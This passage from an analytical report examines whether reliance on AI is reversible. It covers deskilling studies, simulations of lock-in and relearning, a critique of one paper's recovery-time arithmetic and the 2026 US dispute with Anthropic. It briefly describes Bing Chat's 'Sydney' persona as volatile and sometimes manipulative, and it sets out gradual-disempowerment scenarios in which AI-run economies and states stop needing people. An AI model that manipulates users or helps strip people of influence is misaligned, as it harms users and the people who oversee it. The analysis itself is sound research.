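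Part of this gap may come from how the researchers selected their sample. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass with the assistant's help. Exclusions at various steps removed about a quarter of the control group but only 3% of the AI group. A second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the assistant appeared. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had used AI solved 76% of the final questions, against 89% in the control group.

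In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They later solved 65% of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. As with the programmers, people chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison can't show that asking for answers caused the lower scores.

A session of about 15 minutes is unlikely to have erased anyone's knowledge of fractions. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels harder. People who rely on AI may also miss the chance to find out what they can do. But the control group had just had more practice, so some of the gap may be learning that the AI group missed. The experiments don't separate these explanations. Participants also faced no penalty for wrong or skipped answers, so they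 had much less reason to keep trying than a nurse calculating a dose would.

Liu and colleagues say they do not know whether the effect lasts hours or days, or whether it builds up with daily use. If it goes away overnight, it matters mainly where AI can fail in the middle of a task, and a hospital could prepare for such failures by having staff do some of the work unaided every day. The hospital may have to retrain staff if the effect builds up.

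### Whether people recover

None of these experiments followed people from a measured loss of skill back to their former level. The Norwegian trial has the right order of events, but it found no loss. The novice programmers took a second test a week later, but they had shown no loss on the first. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) describes the Turkish pupils who used GPT Tutor as having "recovered fully", but they had matched the control group on the exam, so they had no measured loss to recover from.

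A proper study would measure people's skill before they start using AI, again without it after months of use, and once more after a period of unaided work. It would also need a comparison group that never used AI, because people improve with experience and tests vary in difficulty. In colonoscopy, hospitals could run such a study with records they already keep, provided they switch the software off at a planned time.

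Clinics sometimes give up the software. Zhou's unit tried it for three months and did not continue after finding no significant difference in detection rates (40.1% with it, 41.8% without). Giving up a tool is easy when it makes so little difference. Zhou does not report whether the doctors' unaided work changed afterwards.

Older memory research gives some reason to expect that people who once had a skill can recover it. In 1885 Hermann Ebbinghaus reported memorising lists of meaningless syllables and later timing himself relearning them. After a month, relearning took about a fifth less time than the original learning. He was his own only subject, and practised skills usually last much longer than memorised nonsense syllables, but later researchers have often also found that relearning is faster. Park and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which practised physical skills decay slowly and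 poorly consolidated knowledge decays fast.

An endoscopist with 28 years of practice therefore has a lot to build on when relearning a skill, while a pupil who copied the answers must learn the topic almost from scratch. The pupil may still be able to do this with fairly little effort, since the textbook and the teacher are available. But Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had done coursework with AI showed lasting deficits, so students may not catch up unless someone makes them go back over the material.

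For both the endoscopist and the pupil, the loss of skill looks like a case of costly reversal at worst, and recovery may take little time or effort. Benkard found that an aircraft factory quickly loses what it has learned, but his estimate is for the organisation as a whole, not for any one worker's memory.

### The supply of future experts

A profession can lose a skill even if each of its current members could relearn it, because members retire and new people have to be trained to replace them. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes how AI might interrupt that training. Managers see convincing AI output, conclude that AI has replaced the ability behind it, and hire fewer beginners. The remaining staff keep the firm running by checking the AI's work, but fewer people are learning the job from them. Rohde bases this argument on other people's research and does not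 measure how often this happens.

In August 2026 the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This gap would follow from Rohde's argument, but it could have other causes. People can do many of the exposed jobs from home, and beginners are harder to train remotely, so the spread of remote work might have led firms to hire fewer young people even without AI. Employment is also an indirect measure of skill, because some young people without these jobs may be learning elsewhere, and some who have them may be learning little.

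*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better evidence is scarce. Controlled experiments can measure whether people are learning, but only on a small scale. Data from AI products cover enormous numbers of users but mostly show people applying skills they already have. The paper argues that existing monitoring would probably miss it if AI were eroding learning at scale, though it does not claim that this is already happening.

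A shortage of experienced people could appear slowly. Suppose people in a profession work for 40 years, and for ten years the profession takes in 19% fewer beginners than usual. By the end of the decade, its workforce is less than 5% smaller, and the shortfall is entirely among people with ten years' experience or less. Hiring then returns to normal. Twenty years later, the profession has 19% fewer people with between 20 and 30 years of experience, who often handle the hardest cases and train the others. It can ask older members to stay on or recruit from abroad, but new beginners would need at least 20 years to gain the same experience.

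The profession in this example can still rebuild because four-fifths of the usual number of beginners entered it and learned the work. If hardly anyone had entered for 40 years, or if the usual number had entered but let AI do the parts they were supposed to learn, the last people able to teach the unaided skill would be close to retirement. A shortage of recruits would show up in employment figures, but an employer would have to test beginners without AI to find those who had jobs but lacked the skill.

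## Models of when a population can return from AI to unaided work

A worker who has let a skill lapse may be able to relearn it, but has to want to and keep going while the results are still poor. People often decide whether to use AI by watching how well it works for their colleagues. Once nearly everyone uses it, few people are left to show what skilled unaided work can earn. Nobody has yet tracked a whole profession as it adopted AI and then stopped using it, so researchers use mathematical models. Three models from 2026 differ on how hard a return would be, largely because their assumptions about relearning differ.

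### Workers who copy their colleagues

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a large group of people who all do the same kind of task, either unaided or with AI. Unaided work earns a reward equal to the worker's skill *s*, a number between 0 and 1. Work with AI earns a reward *b*, which is the same for experts and beginners using the same tool.

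Skill rises towards 1 while people work unaided and falls towards 0 while they rely on AI. One time unit is the average time between the points when a person reconsiders how to work. In the main case, skill adapts at a rate of 0.2 per unit in both directions. If people reconsider once a week, a complete beginner reaches a skill of 0.63 after five weeks of unaided work, and an expert who relies on AI for five weeks drops to 0.37.

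At each review, a worker looks at one colleague chosen at random. If that colleague works the other way, the worker copies them with probability

0.5 + 0.4 × (colleague's earnings − own earnings).

If *b* is 0.6, an AI user who has lost all skill and sees an expert earning 1 copies the expert and switches to unaided work with probability 0.66. After switching, the worker earns only what their own skill is worth, which is nothing at first. Workers in this model compare current earnings and do not think ahead.

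These rules give a simple equation for the share *x* of people who use AI. It changes at the rate

0.8*x*(1 − *x*)(*b* − *m*),

where *m* is the average skill of those who still work unaided. In a population of experts *m* is 1, so AI spreads only if *b* is above 1. If skills never eroded, *m* would stay at 1 and people would go back to unaided work as soon as *b* fell below 1 again. With erosion, a population that has lost its skill goes back only when *b* falls below 0.32. Between 0.32 and 1 the system is bistable, because experts stay experts and AI users stay AI users.

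### Why relearning speed sets the point of return

The figure of 0.32 comes from following a "holdout", Lambiotte's term for one person who stops using AI while everyone else continues. The holdout starts with no skill, improves with practice and may return to AI at any review. Meanwhile, other people may copy the holdout and become holdouts themselves, also starting with no skill. Unaided work spreads if each holdout converts, on average, more than one other person before returning to AI.

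The more skilled the holdout, the more often others copy them and the less often they give up. The two rates are equal when the holdout's skill equals *b*. So a holdout converts more than one person on average if their average skill while holding out is higher than *b*. A better tool makes this harder because it raises *b* and leads holdouts to give up sooner. In the main case, the average skill and *b* are equal at 0.32.

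When *b* is 0.6, a holdout needs about 4.6 weeks of practice to earn as much as an AI user, again assuming weekly reviews. By Lambiotte's equations, only about 6% of holdouts last that long. If people relearned twice as fast, they would need 2.3 weeks, and about 25% would last. That would raise the point of return from 0.32 to 0.49, which is still below 0.6, so the population would not go back.

How fast people lose the skill does not affect this threshold, because a holdout starts without it whether the loss took a month or ten years. Lambiotte checked this by placing 20 holdouts among 10,000 simulated AI users without skill. The holdouts' chance of bringing AI use below half fell to zero between *b* = 0.30 and *b* = 0.34, and quadrupling the speed of skill loss made no difference.

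### How easily a population tips

How fast skills erode matters earlier, while people still have skill to lose. At *b* = 0.6, a population whose skills have adjusted to its habits tips into full AI use once more than 59% of people use AI. That threshold falls to 48% if skills erode twice as fast and rises to 71% if they erode half as fast.

The share of AI users and the average skill are not enough to predict whether a population will return to unaided work. Suppose 70% of people use AI, *b* is 0.6, and everyone is either an expert or has no skill, with an average skill of 0.6. If all the unaided workers and 43% of the AI users are experts, the population returns to unaided work. If 20% of the unaided workers and 77% of the AI users are experts, everyone ends up using AI. An unaided worker's skill counts about three times as much as an AI user's because colleagues can see what it earns and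 practice maintains it, while an AI user's skill keeps eroding until they use it again.

Lambiotte also models a temporary rise in AI's appeal, such as a period of low prices. In this version, people pick a way of working at random in 2% of reviews, because a population of experts would otherwise have no AI user to copy. This narrows the bistable range to between 0.48 and 0.82. He then temporarily raises *b* from 0.6 to 1.2. None of 20 simulated populations stayed with AI after a boost of 15 time units, but 30% did after 16 units and all did after 17. If reviews are weekly, 16 units is about four months.

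"Locked in" here means that most people were still using AI 400 time units later, which is nearly eight years if reviews are weekly. Lambiotte notes that random fluctuations would eventually let a finite population escape.

Lambiotte's four-month figure is an illustration, because he has not fitted the model to data. The result depends heavily on how fast skills erode. When erosion was a quarter as fast, the boost had to last 37 units, and when it was four times as fast, 11 were enough. Park and colleagues convert the result of the Polish colonoscopy study into a skill loss of about 2% a week, a tenth of the rate behind the four-month figure. Putting 2% into a formula that Lambiotte fitted to his simulations gives a critical boost of about 79 weeks, although he did not test the formula on erosion that slow. The Polish doctors also used AI only on some days, and the software may not have caused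 their decline.

### A lock-in that patience could end

In the basic model, nobody's earnings depend on what others do, so a person can stop using AI without waiting for anyone else, unlike the typists who were locked into QWERTY. At *b* = 0.6, an AI user without skill who stopped for good would earn less than before for 4.6 weeks, make up the shortfall after about 11 weeks, and be ahead from then on. People stay with AI because they judge unaided work by current earnings and abandon it too soon.

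Workers who could plan three months ahead would therefore need savings, or an employer willing to accept poor work for a few weeks, but they would not need to agree on a date. Lambiotte suggests training people who return to unaided work, which would speed up relearning and so make a return possible while AI is still fairly good. Tools that keep their users mentally engaged would slow the erosion of skills. He expects that with such tools the point of return would stay the same, but a temporary advantage would have to last longer to lock a population in.

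Looking ahead does not always prevent skill loss. *The Capability Transfer* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) shows that AI can leave a worker worse off over a lifetime if whoever decides how to use it has a shorter horizon than the worker, or if the firm ignores what the skill is worth to the worker. A manager whose bonus depends on the next two months' output would have reason to refuse an eleven-week investment, even if they understood the model perfectly.

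### Crowding and polarised skills

Work often loses value when many people produce something similar. For example, a company's advertisements may go unnoticed if they come from the same AI as its competitors'. Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) call this effect crowding. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, they add it to a model otherwise much like Lambiotte's. AI work is worth *b* − *cx*, where *x* is the share of people using AI, so its value falls as more people use it. If *b* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.25, AI work is worth 0.9 to the first user and 0.65 once everyone uses AI.

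Skill erosion pushes people towards AI as more of them use it, while crowding pushes them away. Frigerio and colleagues measure the balance, when expert unaided work is worth 1, by

Γ = (1 − η)/(1 + ρ) − *c*.

Here η is the skill that people keep however long they rely on AI, and ρ is how fast skills adapt divided by how fast people switch between ways of working. Two stable states exist for some values of *b* only if Γ exceeds a small threshold, 0.016 in the main example. With stronger crowding, AI users and unaided workers settle into a stable mix, and gradually lowering *b* brings people back gradually.

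The ratio ρ appears because each person has their own skill level. A simpler version of the model gives every unaided worker the population's average skill. With *c* at 0.25, people then adopt AI en masse when *b* rises above 0.92 and return only when it falls below 0.33. But people who keep working unaided also keep practising, so they stay better than average, and AI has to compete with that higher skill. When Frigerio and colleagues track individual skills that adapt about as fast as people switch, the thresholds move to 0.96 and 0.79, so a much smaller drop in the value of AI is enough for people to return.

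The same persistence can divide a population by skill. Frigerio and colleagues compare simulations in which about 40% of people use AI and the average skill is about 0.6. If people switch often between AI and unaided work, most have close to average skill. If they rarely switch, most are either experts or have almost no skill, a difference the average doesn't show.

The divided population's experts could teach the skill if the profession later wanted it back, an advantage that the model leaves out. Lambiotte's model and that of Frigerio and colleagues both assume that anyone who practises will regain the skill, at a speed that does not depend on whether an expert is still alive. A return is therefore always possible in these models, so lock-in can be costly to reverse but not irreversible.

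Retained skill can remove the lock-in. With *c* at 0.25 and ρ at 1, the condition on Γ fails if people keep at least about 47% of full skill while relying on AI. In Lambiotte's model, a tool that works better for skilled users has a similar effect. In a version with some crowding and exploration, the bistable range of *b* narrows from 0.24 when the user's skill adds nothing to AI work to 0.05 when AI work also earns 0.4 times that skill.

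More varied AI output weakens crowding, which has the less welcome effect of widening the gap between the points of adoption and return. When Frigerio and colleagues lower *c* from 0.25 to 0.10, the point of adoption falls only from 0.96 to 0.95, but the point of return falls from 0.79 to 0.65. They don't conclude that AI output should be monotonous, because variety has value of its own.

### When learning needs existing skill

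Park and colleagues start from a different view of learning, in which people build on what they already know, as a student needs algebra before calculus. They write *H* for human capability and *D* for the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, both between 0 and 1. Capability changes at the rate

α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*.

The first part is learning, which slows near mastery, where 1 − *H* is small, and stops if people delegate everything. It also slows when *H* is close to zero, because there is little to build on, whereas in Lambiotte's model complete beginners learn fastest. The term ε stands for residual capability, such as what schools and training could restore from almost nothing, and Park and colleagues set it at 0.01. The second part is forgetting, which grows with delegation.

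Delegation follows a second equation. It grows when the AI's capability *K* exceeds people's own, and it also grows because people copy one another:

γ(*K* − *H*)*D*(1 − *D*) + δ*D*²(1 − *D*).

Park and colleagues ran this as a noisy simulation of 100 people over 200 steps, with AI able to do about 70% of tasks. For *K* below 0.80, average capability stayed above 0.80. It ended at 0.594 for *K* = 0.85, at 0.162 for *K* = 0.90 and at 0.045 for *K* = 0.95. The steepest fall was near 0.85, which they call the critical threshold. They estimate *K* for real systems by dividing AI scores on four professional tests by expert human scores. By this measure, GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. They treat these values as upper bounds, because AI may do worse at real work than on tests.

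Without noise, the equations have no threshold at 0.85. Fully capable people who delegate nothing remain stable until *K* reaches 1, but people who start with less skill or more delegation can tip at a lower *K*. Park and colleagues attribute the 0.85 figure to random fluctuations that push individuals past the tipping point. The starting point probably matters too. Their simulated people begin with a capability of about 0.8 and delegate about 10% of tasks. From there, with the baseline settings, the second equation makes delegation grow at first whenever *K* is above 0.7. A population that began with more skill could presumably resist a better AI. The threshold therefore depends on the people as well as the AI, so the AI's test score alone cannot show that a society has crossed it.

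One objection to this picture is that people who delegate one task can spend the time getting better at another. Park and colleagues modeled this with two skills. Total capability rose slightly above its original level when AI was good at only one skill and people put all the time they saved into the other, but both skills collapsed when AI was good at both.

### Regular practice without AI

Park and colleagues also simulated a rule that people must do a fixed share of their tasks without AI. These are the results for *K* = 0.9, where AI also fails at random in 5% of steps.

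| Tasks without AI | Final capability |
|---|---|
| No rule | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

Park and colleagues recommend the 20% rule, roughly one day a week, and say that it preserves 92% more capability, which is true relative to a baseline of 0.159. But these people started at about 0.8, so under the rule they still lose more than 60% of their capability and end well below 0.5, the level the paper uses as the line for resilience. Of the rules tried, only the 40% rule gets people above that line.

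Unplanned interruptions had a similar effect. Capability ended at 0.127 when AI never failed and at 0.346 when it failed in a quarter of the steps, since people had to do the work themselves whenever it failed. The direction of both results is easy to believe, because practice helps people keep skills. But the sizes of the effects depend on learning and forgetting rates that nobody has measured over years of AI use, so an employer could not use the table to choose a number of days.

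### How long a return would take

The paper's strongest claim is that a society that delegated a capability for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover it. Park and colleagues support this with a calculation in which capability starts at zero and, with AI completely removed, takes about 2,000 time units to get back to 0.5. But their sensitivity analysis gives recovery times of 28 to 78 units, depending on ε.

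Solving the model's equation for the 2,000-unit case gives about 92 units. The 2,000 figure seems to come from dividing 1 by the initial speed of recovery, which treats that speed as constant, but in the equation people learn faster as soon as they have something to build on.

The claim about a decade fails the same check. The paper's baseline rates are 0.05 for learning and 0.03 for forgetting. At those rates, people who start at 0.8, delegate everything for ten years and then give up AI entirely return to 0.8 after about eight years if a time unit is a month, and after about 20 years if it is a year. Recovery takes at most about 30 years with any choice of unit.

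Only the assumption about residual capability can make this loss permanent. The next table uses the same equation to show how long people take to go from zero to 0.5 without AI.

| Residual capability ε | Time units to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 29 |
| 0.1 | 45 |
| 0.01 | 92 |
| 0.0001 | 184 |
| 0 | never |

If ε, the capability that remains, is exactly zero, learning never starts. Park and colleagues prove this, but it follows directly from assuming that learning requires existing capability. Any ε above zero allows a recovery, and making it a hundred times smaller only doubles the time. Park and colleagues assume an ε of 0.25 for one person and 0.01 for an institution that has lost a capability, without measuring either for AI use. A surviving practitioner, a usable set of records or the chance to rediscover the skill by trial and error would keep ε above zero. Park and colleagues recommend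 keeping it above about 0.10 with apprenticeships, documentation and training programmes.

All these recovery times also assume that people stop using AI. If AI remains available and better than they are, then under the delegation equation they return to it, whatever the value of ε. Their dependence could then be irreversible in practice, even though a few years of unaided work would restore their skill.

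### What the data can support

Park and colleagues set their forgetting rates from studies of pupils, endoscopists, pilots and users of satellite navigation. Each study provided one decline over one period, and they chose the rate that reproduced it. A curve with one adjustable rate can always fit one data point, so these fits cannot test the model, as Park and colleagues concede.

Park and colleagues' main test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international survey of 15-year-old pupils, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet use as a proxy for delegation. Their three-parameter model accounts for about 95% of the variation in 102 scores. But the pandemic, new curricula and population changes could also have lowered scores, and they accept that their analysis cannot establish the cause. They note that scores were already falling before the pandemic and fell more where internet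 use was higher. The series also ends before generative AI was in wide use, and no country in it gave up the internet, so it cannot test a model's predictions about a return. They describe the threshold as a hypothesis and say that the evidence does not yet support the existence of two stable states.

The same gap appears in other models. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which a stable state of high human ability can disappear, but calls irreversible decline caused by AI "a modeling hypothesis and an open empirical question". *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (Krakauer, 2026) finds two stable states even for a single user, who relies on a tool more as their own competence falls. In this model, someone who never learned the task collapses into dependence once the tool's availability reaches about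 38% of its maximum, while a well-trained person stays competent until about 87%. Competence returns only when availability falls far below the level at which it collapsed. Krakauer grades the evidence for the two states as moderate and indirect.

Krakauer proposes testing this by increasing and then reducing the same people's access to a tool. A hospital could allow detection software on one day a week, then three, then five, and then reverse the steps, measuring doctors' unaided work at each. If their unaided work was as good at three days on the way down as on the way up, allowing for experience and time to adjust, that would count against two stable states. The Norwegian trial could not test for two stable states because it removed the software completely, and in all these models people without access to AI start practising again.

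## Which kind of lock-in dependence on AI would produce

A hospital that uses AI depends on it in several ways. It has a contract with a supplier, and its procedures assume that the software is running. Its doctors may have become worse at working without AI, and its newest trainees may never have worked without it. The hospital also answers to a government that may use AI to draft regulations. Some of these dependences would take days to undo, while others might last longer than the careers of the current staff.

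For each of seven layers of dependence, the table lists what is gone, what remains, who could reverse the loss, and how long they would need. The entries describe a hypothetical case in which people have left most of the work to AI for about ten years. They are judgements, because nobody has yet observed dependence on today's AI for that long.

| Layer | What is gone | What remains | Who could reverse it | Rough time | Likely kind of loss |
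|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | One company's models | Rival models, the user's own data | The user | Days to months | Costly reversal |
| Workflow | Procedures and staffing that work without AI | Old manuals, some former staff | The organisation | Months to a few years | Costly reversal, except for the unrecorded reasons behind old decisions |
| Individual skill | Speed and accuracy without AI | Earlier learning | The worker, if the employer allows time | Weeks to months, or years for people who never learned | Costly reversal |
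| Training of new experts | Ten years' intake of practised beginners | Older experts, textbooks, experts abroad | A profession or a state | 10 to 30 years | Costly reversal while someone can still teach |
| Written knowledge made without AI | Records that nobody made | Older archives | Nobody, for the missing records | Never, for the missing records | True irreversibility, usually with modest harm |
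| Public institutions | Officials' experience, the state's need for its citizens | Laws, elections | Voters and legislators | Years to decades | Costly reversal or practical irreversibility |
| Power to decide | An authority able to order a reversal | Popular support, perhaps other states | Whoever still holds power | Unknown | Practical irreversibility, or true irreversibility in an extreme case |

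### Changing the supplier

In 2026 the US government ordered its agencies to give up an AI supplier, Anthropic, at short notice. The company's model, Claude, had been available to all three branches of government since the previous year, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys services for other agencies, had arranged this. FedScoop reports that Department of Commerce staff used Claude to produce analytical reports and charts, and that a national laboratory in Idaho was trying it for coding.

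PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* describes how the arrangement broke down over military use. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and months of talks failed. On 27 February President Trump told most agencies to stop using the company's AI immediately, but he gave the Pentagon six months because the technology was already built into its military platforms. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reports that the Defense Secretary gave Anthropic the same period to hand over its services to another provider.

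The State, Treasury, and Health and Human Services departments said they stopped using Anthropic's tools the following Monday, and agencies were switching to rivals such as OpenAI, according to Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute* (2026). The law firm Goodwin (2026) writes that agencies reported phasing the tools out, so some use may have continued longer. On 26 March a federal court in California paused the president's order. GSA (2026), which had removed Anthropic from its AI platform and list of approved suppliers, then announced that it was restoring the company's earlier status.

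For some office work, leaving a supplier took a few days, at least officially. The announcements do not show how much work the agencies lost or how well the replacements did it. The switch did not make the agencies less dependent on AI, since they replaced one model with another, and it did not test whether the staff could still write the reports alone.

Switching providers also helps only if the new provider does not share the fault. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that failures may become correlated when essential institutions rely on the same models or infrastructure. Customers can easily escape one company's price rise if its competitors are cheaper, but they cannot easily escape a weakness common to all the leading models.

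### Workflows and the people who understand them

Procedures are harder to restore than contracts because staff keep part of them in their heads. Rohde cites a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of experienced programmers working on their own large software projects. They took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. AI coding tools have improved greatly since then, so the 19% is a poor guide to their effect on speed now. But the programmers also accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and found that it did not use what they knew about the project, such as which older software the code had to keep working with. They evidently knew things about their software that the AI could not get from the code.

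Suppose AI maintains such a project for ten years and the programmers leave. If a line of code treats one customer differently because of an unwritten promise, new programmers cannot find the reason by testing the software. Losses like this are truly irreversible but mostly small, since the company can make a new agreement with the customer.

Rohde compares an organisation's loss of reviewers, mentors and beginners to a debt. The loss may not cause problems until something unusual goes wrong, when the organisation has least time to hire and train people.

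A profession may stop training people before AI can do their job. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), a paper on how people might slowly lose influence to AI, calls this anticipatory disinvestment. Firms and students who expect AI to take over a task put less money and time into training for it, which makes the task more dependent on AI. If they are wrong, the profession has too few beginners and no AI that can do the work.

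### Records made without AI

People returning to unaided work would need reliable accounts of how others did it. Archives from before the spread of AI will still exist, so a future doctor could read how doctors in 2015 reasoned about a difficult case. But if AI writes the case notes from 2030 to 2040, nobody can later produce the notes doctors would have written. This loss is truly irreversible, though the harm is limited because doctors can start writing notes again as soon as they take the work back.

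A more awkward problem is that AI text mixes with other text and then shapes later AI. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes manipulative character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and journalists wrote about it, so it entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies can now fall into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. Companies usually adjust their products to prevent this, but the text stays in circulation.

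Some knowledge has never been archived. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) lists the erosion of local and Indigenous knowledge among AI's effects. It draws on a literature review and six interviews, offered as illustrations rather than as a measure of how common the problem is. If farmers follow software and stop teaching their children about the land, unrecorded place names could disappear completely, as much of Tasmania's first languages did.

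### The case that most of it is reversible

In most of these layers, people could rebuild from what remains. Offices keep old manuals, some professionals still practise, and rival suppliers compete for customers. A replacement that does the same job may also be enough, and Sienicki and Sienicki say that even a civilisation could recover without reproducing today's institutions or technologies.

AI will probably not spread at the same speed everywhere either. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects the United States, China and the European Union to take different paths because their laws, economies and political systems differ. If he is right, a skill that disappears in one country may survive in another, which could then send teachers, much as Satawal supplied a navigator to Hawaii.

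AI might itself speed up a return, an advantage Hawaii did not have when it lost its navigators. Pardos and Bhandari found that hints from ChatGPT helped people learn mathematics, and an AI tutor could correct thousands of learners at once. This would be especially useful in a profession with few surviving experts, who could concentrate on the cases the tutor gets wrong.

AI's help in learning to do without it may be missing when people need it most. If they are leaving AI because one company has raised its prices, another company's model can teach them. But a long power failure or a cyberattack could take every model out of service. If people have found that AI systems mislead them, they would have to check each lesson against human experts or older books. Those experts and books therefore matter more than their everyday use suggests.

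Even so, heavy reliance does not by itself make a loss permanent, a point Sienicki and Sienicki make about human influence over society as a whole. People who delegate decisions may keep the right to take them back, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions able to change the arrangement. By their definition, people have permanently lost their influence only when there is no longer a realistic way to restore it.

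### When society no longer needs people's work

People may remain able to do without AI but lack the power to make their society give it up. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen to most of humanity even if no AI system tries to seize power. In their account, economies, cultures and states serve people both because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. This dependence on people is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

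Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60% of US output has gone to workers for over a century, and that consumer spending equals around 70% of output. Workers' spending gives companies a reason to make what workers want. If AI does the work and governments do not redistribute the profits, households have less to spend and companies have less reason to serve them.

States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives even a dictator some reason to keep people productive and fairly content. A state funded by taxes on AI companies could neglect its citizens with fewer consequences. If AI also runs the police and the army, there are no officers or soldiers to refuse orders, and better surveillance may stop a revolt before it starts. Culture has had a similar safeguard, since an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology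 without human followers.

Attempts to protect people in one area can expose them in another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies heavily and pays every citizen an income. Nobody is poor, but citizens now depend on the state for their income, and the state no longer needs their labour or taxes. A later government could cut the payments, and citizens could not put pressure on it by withholding either.

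Kulveit and colleagues support this with the example of rentier states, which rely on income from oil or similar sources and tend to be less accountable to their citizens because they need less tax from them. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that are already strong may survive a change in the state's source of income. On the other hand, even the richest oil state needs people to run its ministries and guard its leaders, and a state run by AI might not.

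The paper describes the resulting loss of influence as "effectively irreversible". As long as people survive, this would be practical irreversibility, because they would still be able to govern themselves if they had the authority but would have no power to regain it. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in human extinction, which would be truly irreversible. They believe people can still intervene, although they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

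A government might also decline to rebuild its abilities while it still has the authority to do so. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes institutions that keep moving analysts from prevention to the latest crisis until too few experts remain to question what AI systems recommend. The institutions could hire and train more, but this would compete for funding with the next emergency and with AI that does the work faster. In Sahoo's simulation, the loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with some common safeguards. These figures come from a stylised model of a kind of government that does not yet exist, so they are not forecasts. The budget argument does not depend on them. The US Congress has similarly left its Office of Technology Assessment closed while keeping the law that created it.

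### Competition and the first to withdraw

Kulveit and colleagues also expect competition to penalise restraint in using AI. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that lets AI decide, and a country may fall behind a rival that automates its army or economy. The first to return to unaided work would therefore be at a disadvantage against competitors that still use AI.

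This obstacle differs from the one Sweden overcame in 1967. No driver wants to stay on the left once everyone else drives on the right, but a company that keeps AI after every other company has given it up may do best.

Suppose two rival countries each decide whether to withdraw AI from some part of government. If both withdraw, each gets 3, and if both keep AI, each gets 2. If only one withdraws, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each country does better by keeping AI whatever the other does, since 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 0, so both end up with 2 although both would prefer 3. Agreeing on a date to withdraw does not solve this, because each gains by breaking the agreement.

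A penalty *p* for any country that keeps AI changes these payoffs. Keeping AI while the other country withdraws now gives 4 − *p*, which is less than the 3 from withdrawing together if *p* is above 1. Neither country then wants to leave an agreement that the other is honouring. Withdrawing alone still gives 0, which is worse than the 2 − *p* from both keeping AI as long as *p* is below 2. With a penalty between 1 and 2, the countries therefore face the same kind of problem as Sweden's drivers, and a credible date is enough. If *p* is above 2, each country would withdraw even if the other did not.

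Someone has to detect violations and impose penalties. A government can do this to its own companies, but no authority stands above governments, and secret use of AI is much harder to spot than a car on the wrong side of the road. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard rules that limit AI's influence mostly as stopgaps. As AI becomes more valuable, people gain more by evading the rules. If only some countries limit AI's influence, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least say.

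Competition has this effect only where AI gives a real advantage. Zhou's endoscopy unit seems to have lost nothing by giving up its detection software. The advantage may be large in other work, and will probably become large in more kinds of work as AI improves.

### Whether people would resist

Jedlička thinks that scenarios of gradual decline leave out people's resistance to it. He says Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that speeds up the loss of human influence but none that slows it down, and treat society as passive. He points to the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded protection from AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising.

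According to Jedlička, people might react to advanced AI before it arrives. If enough of them believe it is coming, their fear or enthusiasm could change laws and investment and so redirect or prevent the development they expected. He calls such a break a "social singularity". A warning of permanent dependence on AI would then be self-defeating, because people would act on it and prevent that dependence.

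The criticism of Kulveit and colleagues is partly unfair. They do consider whether markets, states and culture could keep one another in check, and explain why those checks might weaken as AI spreads. They also discuss strikes and uprisings. A strike hurts an employer less if AI can take over the strikers' work, and a revolt is harder to organise under constant surveillance. Jedlička's own examples are also mixed. He concedes that machine-breaking often had only a brief direct effect, and power looms spread despite it.

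Both sides may be right about different periods. Opponents have more power while employers and governments still need them, so their best chance to resist comes early, when the harm is also hardest to prove. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupts it. He adds that if a government suppresses the unrest, the existing order may end up stronger, possibly permanently.

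A reversal would also have opponents. Jedlička expects people who work for AI companies, supply their infrastructure or otherwise make a living from the industry to form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" with money and political influence. Others may defend artificial companions they have become attached to. Both groups are likely to grow the longer the dependence lasts. A legislature could then have full legal power to order a reversal but never find a majority for it.

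### Institutions that could outlast all opposition

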